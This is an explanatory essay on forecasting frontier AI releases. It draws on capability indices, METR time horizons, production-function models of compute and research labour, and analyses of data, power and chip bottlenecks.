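# Is steady, incremental progress the right model for forecasting AI model releases?

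## What does it mean to forecast model releases from steady progress?

Forecasting AI model releases means estimating when developers will publish new AI models and how capable those models will be. One simple method, the steady-progress model, is to pick a measure of capability, work out how fast the best models have been improving on it, and assume that rate will continue. Defenders of this method usually argue that AI improves through many inputs at once, including computing power, data and training methods, so a problem with any one of them should not stop progress overall.

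Most such forecasts are about frontier models, whose general capabilities are at or near the best available when they are released. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released most frontier models.

### From training to release

Developers make a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, a very large neural network learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Engineers track its errors with the pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln p over text the network has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. If p is typically one in eight, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.1. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

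Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, developers have also used RL to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

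The developer then tests the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), looks for faults and dangerous abilities, and decides whether to offer it to the public and in what form. The model is released on the day outsiders get access to it.

A release is an event whose date somebody chooses, and the model's capability already exists before the announcement. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored them at 161, 159 and 156 on its capability index. None was a record-setting release, meaning one that scores above every earlier model, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 a month before. A forecaster can correctly predict how good the best model will be by July and still be wrong about which company releases which model, and when.

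### Three claims

The steady-progress view holds that no single bottleneck will halt progress, that capability rises at a steady rate, and that developers release models at regular intervals, each reflecting the capability reached by then. A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the others yields little. People tend to assert these three claims together, but any one can be true while another is false.

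For example, progress can speed up when it meets no bottleneck. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, the claim about bottlenecks holds, but the rate of progress is not steady. Outsiders cannot fully check the findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

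Progress can also be steady when there is a bottleneck. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that capability appears to grow linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. If compute were the only scarce input and its supply grew by the same percentage every year, capability would rise by the same number of points every year until the supply stopped growing. Steady past progress is therefore only weak evidence that no single input can stop it.

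The pace of model releases can also differ from the pace of capability gains. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, developers released dozens of models, but the record on Epoch AI's index rose only from 126.2 to 126.5. From September 2024 to June 2026, the record rose almost linearly, but the gaps between record-setting releases ranged from 16 to 104 days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

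A single benchmark is a poor ruler for long trends. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by fitting many benchmarks together on one scale, borrowing from item response theory, the statistics that let examiners compare students who sat different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated result. Its core is one equation:

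score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. α is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but a steepness of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. An AI model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, since 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97 and σ(0.97) is 72%, but only 59% on WeirdML. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

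Even if C rises in a straight line, the score on any one benchmark follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off near the top. If C rises 14 points a year, a frontier that started at 20% on ARC-AGI would reach 80% in about eleven months, and its score would barely move after that. A flattening benchmark score is therefore not evidence by itself that progress has slowed.

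Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI doesn't use release dates to fit the scores, so a linear trend in ECI over time is an empirical finding.

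The index's scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data, and the 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The equation also reduces every skill to one number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, so the index can overstate some models' abilities.

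### The time horizon

METR uses a more concrete unit, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, describes their range. Identifying which of a few files probably holds a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal word codes have been scrambled takes about eight hours.

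AI models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. METR fits a smooth curve to this decline, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write in a form equivalent to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(T)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human T minutes, a reflects the AI model's ability, and b is how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is H = 2^(a/b) minutes. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes.

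The logarithm explains why steady progress on this measure means a constant doubling time. If b is the same for every AI model, an assumption that improved the fit in Nguyen and Fithian's tests, then doubling the horizon requires raising a by exactly b. Each doubling adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, the left side of the equation, on every task in the set. A steady forecast is therefore

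H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

with H₀ the horizon today and d the doubling time. With d at four months, a two-hour horizon becomes sixteen hours in a year.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours; the AI is usually several times faster. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

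ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters less for trend forecasts, which depend more on the slope than on the level. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. One asked AI models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A model with a long horizon on checkable software tasks will not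 necessarily do well at work that requires judgement.

The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the time horizon from their capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. So linear growth in ECI points and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

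It is unclear whether either scale has equal units. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, which makes a jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. I don't see a choice of scale that avoids this problem, so "steady" has to mean steady in ECI points or in doublings of the horizon.

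### Four forecasting models

Let C(t) be frontier capability t years from now, measured on a stated scale such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, and let C₀ be its level today. Forecasters disagree about the shape of C(t), and most of their forecasts fit one of four formulas.

In a steady-progress model, capability keeps rising at a constant rate r:

C(t) = C₀ + r·t

In a plateau model, improvement slows towards a ceiling K. The usual curve is an S that starts from a floor F and is steepest at a midpoint m, with k setting how steep:

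C(t) = F + (K − F) · σ(k(t − m))

In a trend-break model, the rate changes from r₁ to r₂ at some date B and then holds at the new value:

C(t) = C₀ + r₁·t before B, and C₀ + r₁·B + r₂·(t − B) after it

In a sudden-gain model, capability leaps by an amount J, far more than the earlier trend implies, within a short time around a date S:

C(t) = C₀ + r·t before S, and C₀ + r·t + J after it

To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose all four models start at 14 ECI points a year. The plateau model has its midpoint today and its ceiling 10 points above today's level. After six months, the rate doubles in the trend-break model, and the sudden-gain model adds 10 extra points at once.

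| Forecasting model | Gain after 3 months | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 3.5 | 14 | 28 |
| Plateau | 3.4 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Trend break | 3.5 | 21 | 49 |
| Sudden gain | 3.5 | 24 | 38 |

The forecasts are practically identical after three months but up to 39 points apart after two years, so a good fit to recent data does little to show which is right. This problem is worst for the plateau model, because the early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth. METR notes that small differences in such data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

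### The basic forecast

A steady forecast of releases needs a rate and an interval. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, and its list of record-setting releases over that period works out at one about every 53 days. The expected step from one record to the next is then

14 × 53/365 ≈ 2 points

At 5 points per doubling, that is a time horizon about a third longer.

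Claude Fable 5 set its record on 9 June 2026, so the rule predicts the next record around 1 August. Epoch AI's trend line is at about 164 on that date, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 161 to 169. That interval is about four times as wide as the step, so the rule predicts the average of many releases much better than it predicts the next one. Epoch AI's data include releases up to 13 August, and none of them had beaten Claude Fable 5. Past gaps between records have been as long as 104 days, so a delay of this size is only weak evidence against the trend.

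A steady-progress forecast depends on which past period is used to set the rate, and that choice matters more the further ahead the forecast reaches. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* started from time horizons that had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. It raised its median guess to 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster. METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. If the time horizon starts at the 320 minutes METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, it reaches about 22 hours by the end of 2026 at the slower rate and about 120 hours at the faster one.

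## Why would no single bottleneck stop progress?

AI developers can improve a model by buying more compute, gathering or generating more training data, finding better algorithms, doing more reinforcement learning, or letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. People who doubt that any one bottleneck could halt progress argue that when one of these inputs runs short, developers can rely more on the others.

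*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, sets out much of this argument. But it leaves open whether each obstacle it considers would halt progress for years or only slow it down.

### How the argument works

A shortage gives developers more reason to find a way around it. If they run out of fresh text to train on, a method that learns as much from half the text becomes more valuable, as does a way to generate good training data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may search harder for new kinds of algorithm if scaling up the present kind reaches a limit. But a shortage can also make some other inputs less valuable. When chips are scarce, for example, an extra researcher who needs them for experiments is worth less.

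Progress in algorithms also comes mostly from small improvements. Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's gains largely to accumulated incremental changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. As a hypothetical example, if fifty changes each made training 2.2% more efficient, they would multiply to a threefold gain. If five of them failed, the gain would still be 2.7-fold.

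Several developers are also looking for ways past each obstacle at the same time. If five companies each had an independent 30% chance of getting past an obstacle within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real companies' chances are less independent because they buy similar chips and train on much of the same text, so a shortage of either could affect them all at once.

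Genewein and colleagues combine three sources of growth in one calculation. Over roughly the past decade, the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5 times. Algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplying these gives the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware:

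1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11 times a year

At that rate, effective compute grows tenfold in about 11 months. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the same increase would take about 18 months. If algorithms stopped improving instead, it would take about 21 months. Losing any one source of growth would slow progress considerably but not stop it.

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that the three trends are independent. Researchers use compute to test new algorithms. If finding better algorithms requires ever more compute for experiments, a freeze in hardware would also slow algorithmic progress, and 18 months would be too optimistic.

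### A stall at human level

Genewein and colleagues think it is implausible that progress would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then stall exactly there. By AGI, they mean AI that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks.

Suppose research hit an obstacle and individual models stopped improving at human level. Effective compute could still grow, so developers could run more copies of the same model. If it grew tenfold a year, which assumes that spending on hardware keeps rising, a developer running a thousand copies could run a million three years later. The copies could divide up a large problem, specialise, and share what they learn much faster than people can. A big enough group might outperform human organisations, even if no single copy was better than a person.

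For progress to stall at human level, something would have to stop individual models from improving, and something would also have to keep larger groups of models from achieving more. Genewein and colleagues list frictions ranging from data shortages and rising costs to deliberate slowdowns by governments, and conclude that several of them would have to be hard blockers.

A weak point in the argument is the step from individual models to groups, because nobody yet knows how much a group of AI models gains from size, or on which tasks. Genewein and colleagues also give some weight to an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models trained on human writing cannot form fundamentally new concepts. Such a barrier could keep individual models near human level, although they think groups of models might still get past it.

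It also does little to support a forecast of the next few releases. Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that progress will either plateau before AGI or continue fairly smoothly beyond it. A single obstacle could cause an early plateau if developers found no way around it, without several obstacles having to coincide at one particular level of ability.

### How well can one input replace another?

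Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For AI research it takes this form:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for research, L is research labour by people or AI models, and Y is the effective amount of research per year. The weight a sets how important compute is, and ρ (rho) how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, they approach perfect complements, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, where more of one is useless without more of the other.

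Take today's K, L and Y as 1 each, set a to 0.5, and raise labour tenfold while compute stays fixed. With ρ = −1, for example,

Y = (0.5 × 1⁻¹ + 0.5 × 10⁻¹)⁻¹ = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8

| ρ | Research output with 10 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | none |
| approaching 0 | 3.2 | none |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

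Output has a ceiling whenever ρ is negative, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. That ceiling is a^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, it is so high that it would hardly matter for years. With ρ at −4, even unlimited labour from AI researchers would raise output by less than a fifth. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also uses a ρ of −0.2, at which progress levels off at about 30 times its present pace.

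The ceiling also depends on the weight a. At ρ = −1, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10. A developer with plenty of compute and too few researchers would be in roughly that position, and could gain a lot from extra labour before compute limited its progress.

A ceiling on Y limits the speed of research, which is different from stopping it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

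dA/dt = θ · A^φ · Y^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a scaling constant. φ (phi) reflects whether better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ (lambda) accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. A keeps rising even if Y stays at its ceiling. A compute bottleneck in this sense prevents research from speeding up without limit. Forecasters who use "bottleneck" to mean a halt are making a much stronger claim.

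Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution directly. They collected estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute should use more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the strength of that response. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

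Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate was σ = 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, tenfold labour would raise output 4.6 times in the example above. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, reasoning that bigger frontier models require bigger tests. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, tenfold labour would not raise output unless the company could also run more experiments.

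The results differ because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. Which estimate is more relevant depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI researchers become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the same compute will support a larger number of useful experiments.

Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the frontier-experiment estimate in particular could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. The study has so few observations, and its results differ so much, that it rules out almost none of the range in the table.

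The tasks that make up research labour can hold one another back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. If all tasks have equal weight, the substitution parameter ρ is −1, and AI makes nine tenths of the work ten times as productive, total output rises by a factor of 5.3 rather than 10, because the remaining tenth goes no faster. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which the paper describes as a possible bottleneck in its own right.

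### When pretraining stood still

The best evidence that one input can take over from another comes from pretraining and RL. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses going back to its first Claude model. OpenAI had released its own two weeks earlier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. Comparing two models with equal losses can therefore show how much the later stages of training add.

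The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
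| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed, but the score rose 22 points. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to large-scale RL. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

The Claude models are the closest example of progress continuing after one of its sources stalled. Their pretraining loss didn't improve between June 2024 and February 2025, but their scores rose 10.5 points in those eight months. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier as a whole. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have seen a plateau and missed this improvement.

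Pretraining later recovered. Anthropic's loss fell to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to 0.225 with an unreleased internal model in November. Developers had kept improving models by another method while gains from pretraining were small, as we would expect if no single bottleneck can stop progress.

Kaplan expects similar substitution if developers agree to limit pretraining, as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed. Developers could put smaller pretrained models through more intensive RL, or even move some ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also worries that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Nobody has yet imposed such a limit, so these are only predictions.

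The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 doesn't directly test the production function, because RL uses compute too. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. The comparison therefore shows that developers can get more capability without better pretraining, but not that they can do so without more compute.

### Algorithms in place of training compute

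Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that a model's total training compute is now a much poorer guide to its ability than its pretraining loss. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Outside estimates had usually been higher. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run, as AI makes its researchers more productive.

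According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes RL and other later training, so Anthropic has not simply moved the missing compute to another stage. But the figure covers "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more.

This is good evidence that better algorithms can replace larger training runs, but much weaker evidence that they can replace compute in general. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Even a model trained with little compute can rely on a technique that took many compute-intensive experiments to find.

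Pretraining loss is a limited measure of progress. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan treats it as a rough lower bound on capability, meaning that a model with a low loss is unlikely to be weak, but one with a higher loss may be very strong. Loss is therefore useful for predicting what a pretrained model can do before further training, but unreliable for ranking finished models.

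Developers could also make their losses look worse if they had a reason to, such as a shared limit. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says they could change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls at the end of training, or add a second training objective. Either could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after RL, and customers wouldn't notice. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and its poor loss would be a weak indicator of its intelligence.

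### What a doubling of speed rules out

In November 2026, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is direct evidence on labour and compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) asks what this implies about a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, which increases total research effort and so produces more capable AI.

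The production function describes the middle link, from labour to effort. Davidson notes that research labour had accelerated because of AI, but compute growth had not. If compute were a strong bottleneck, the extra labour should have made little difference. Progress still roughly doubled in speed, which Davidson thinks rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists have endorsed.

In the production function with equal weights and compute held to its earlier trend, doubling research output takes four times the labour as ρ approaches 0, and about 4.5 times at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −1 or lower, no amount of labour is enough, so a doubling would rule out those values. But METR's uncertainty range begins at a speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would rule out only values of ρ below about −2.6.

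Davidson still thinks compute may become a bottleneck, but perhaps only after more acceleration, and had always considered this the most plausible version of the bottleneck view. Suppose a company has twice as much compute as its researchers can use. Doubling its labour would double its output even if labour and compute were perfect complements, but adding more labour after that would achieve nothing. From the first doubling alone, an observer couldn't tell this company from one where labour can replace compute.

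Some algorithms may also work, or be shown to work, only in larger training runs. If much past progress came from such algorithms, progress would slow once training runs stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers a company had. METR did not foresee any bottleneck, which Davidson counts as evidence against such a slowdown, but Davidson still considers compute bottlenecks plausible.

The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. Davidson thinks part of it came from AI progress becoming easier, for instance because RL opened up easy gains, rather than from increased effort. The larger that part was, the less we can learn from the doubling about whether labour can replace compute. The doubling would instead be evidence that the same amount of research now produces more progress.

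### Why the rate can still change

Even if no single bottleneck can stop AI, progress need not be steady. In the equation for improving algorithms, suppose φ is 0 and λ is 1, so that constant research effort adds the same amount of quality each year. If quality rises from 1 to 3 in the first year, it reaches 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Progress slows sharply in percentage terms, from a threefold gain to 1.7-fold and then 1.4-fold, even though nothing has blocked it.

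Steady percentage growth needs research effort that also grows by a steady percentage. When φ is below 1, the growth rate of algorithms then settles at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of effort. If effort starts to grow faster, so does progress. The steady-progress model therefore depends on how quickly inputs will grow, as well as on none of them running out.

AI itself can change that growth rate. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress may keep accelerating as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow. Progress has already changed speed without stopping. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that Epoch's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's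 loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Speeding up one part of research can also move the bottleneck to another. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than could be reviewed by the two researchers, who estimate that a full review would take months. Checking had become the bottleneck because it was no faster than before. The same could happen in AI research if people remain responsible for checking what AI agents find.

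Several mild constraints can slow progress almost as much as one severe one. In Genewein and colleagues' calculation, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year instead of elevenfold if hardware prices, spending and algorithms each took 18 months to deliver the growth that used to take 12. If spending on hardware stopped growing altogether but nothing else slowed, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

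## Which bottlenecks have been proposed, and how have they fared?

Forecasters have expected AI progress to slow for lack of training data, electricity, chips, money, reinforcement learning tasks, or good judgement on work whose success is hard to check. By December 2026 none of these shortages had stopped progress. Some eased as suppliers produced more, and where others remained, developers found ways to improve models without the scarce input. China's shortage of advanced chips holds back Chinese developers but not their American competitors.

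### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether power, chips, data or latency would end the growth in training compute before 2030. At the time, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The paper estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data a single developer could obtain, and how large a training run each of the four constraints would allow.

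| Possible limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

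The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. Latency is the unavoidable delay in each step of training. Each batch of text must be processed before the next one starts, and a larger model takes longer to process each batch. Developers can use bigger batches to reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain batch size this brings little benefit, and extra chips cannot make the run finish sooner.

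Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

Developers have stayed at the frontier with training runs far below these limits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, and fourfold annual growth from there would have led to runs of about 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. But Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a hundredth of the lowest limit in the table. Even if the largest models took several times more, they would still be far below that limit.

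The study therefore answered its question reasonably well, but that question became less important for predicting capability. Power and chips still matter because developers need them for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and running finished models each account for roughly a third of AI power use.

### Training data

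Pretraining uses a lot of human writing, and developers have expanded their training runs much faster than people produce new text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by only 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable data.

A common rule of thumb shows how a data shortage would limit training. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) per token, and compute goes furthest at about 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters and D tokens, the compute C is then

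C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

With 400 trillion tokens, this gives about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, close to the low end of Epoch AI's range for data. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, a developer with half the data can efficiently use only a quarter of the compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of the low estimate of supply. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers use more tokens per parameter than the rule suggests and would run short of data sooner.

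*Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, predicts that natural text will run out at about the time growth in training compute slows, between 2027 and 2029. Developers have already reduced their dependence on natural text by using synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A shortage of text should show up first in pretraining loss, because pretraining uses the most text. But OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, and Anthropic's has also improved. Human writing is still limited, so developers have worked around the shortage rather than removed it. How long they can do so depends on how much models can learn from synthetic data. The loss figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from synthetic data and how much from better algorithms.

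### Electricity and construction time

Epoch AI based its power forecast on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Counting cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last 3 times as long:

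27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

All US data centres together used an average of about 20 GW at the time. A single 6 GW training run would have added about 30% to that, but it would have needed only about 0.5% of the roughly 1,200 GW of total US generating capacity.

By the same method, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 68 MW, even if efficiency has not improved since 2024. Colossus, the data centre xAI built to train its Grok models, needs about 300 MW. So electricity for one training run was not a serious obstacle for the best-equipped developers in 2026, unless they trained on a much larger scale.

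Total power demand is a harder problem. Epoch AI expected power capacity at AI data centres to rise from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, or 47% a year. Technology companies have tried to secure power by buying the output of particular plants. Amazon, for example, contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centre. Two utilities objected that the arrangement avoided shared grid costs, and asked for a limit of 300 MW.

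Developers can also pay for new power plants. Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and that companies could expand gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to do so. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity, but it has to plan years ahead.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* extends this point to whole data centres. xAI finished Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for a project that size. Meta expects to finish its Hyperion site, which will need more than 1.5 GW, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. If a data centre ten times larger takes two years to plan and build, the largest one can grow 3.2-fold a year. If it takes four years, growth falls to 1.8-fold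 a year, even with no shortage of money or electricity.

Longer construction times affect every developer that wants to expand, but those that started building early or can link several existing sites will have more compute in the meantime.

### Chips and memory

In 2024, manufacturing capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the supply of AI chips. Advanced packaging joins a processor and its memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI expected manufacturers' planned expansions to provide enough of both for a developer to train on the equivalent of about 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030, though the estimate had a wide range of uncertainty.

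Production has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it develops with Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The new chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

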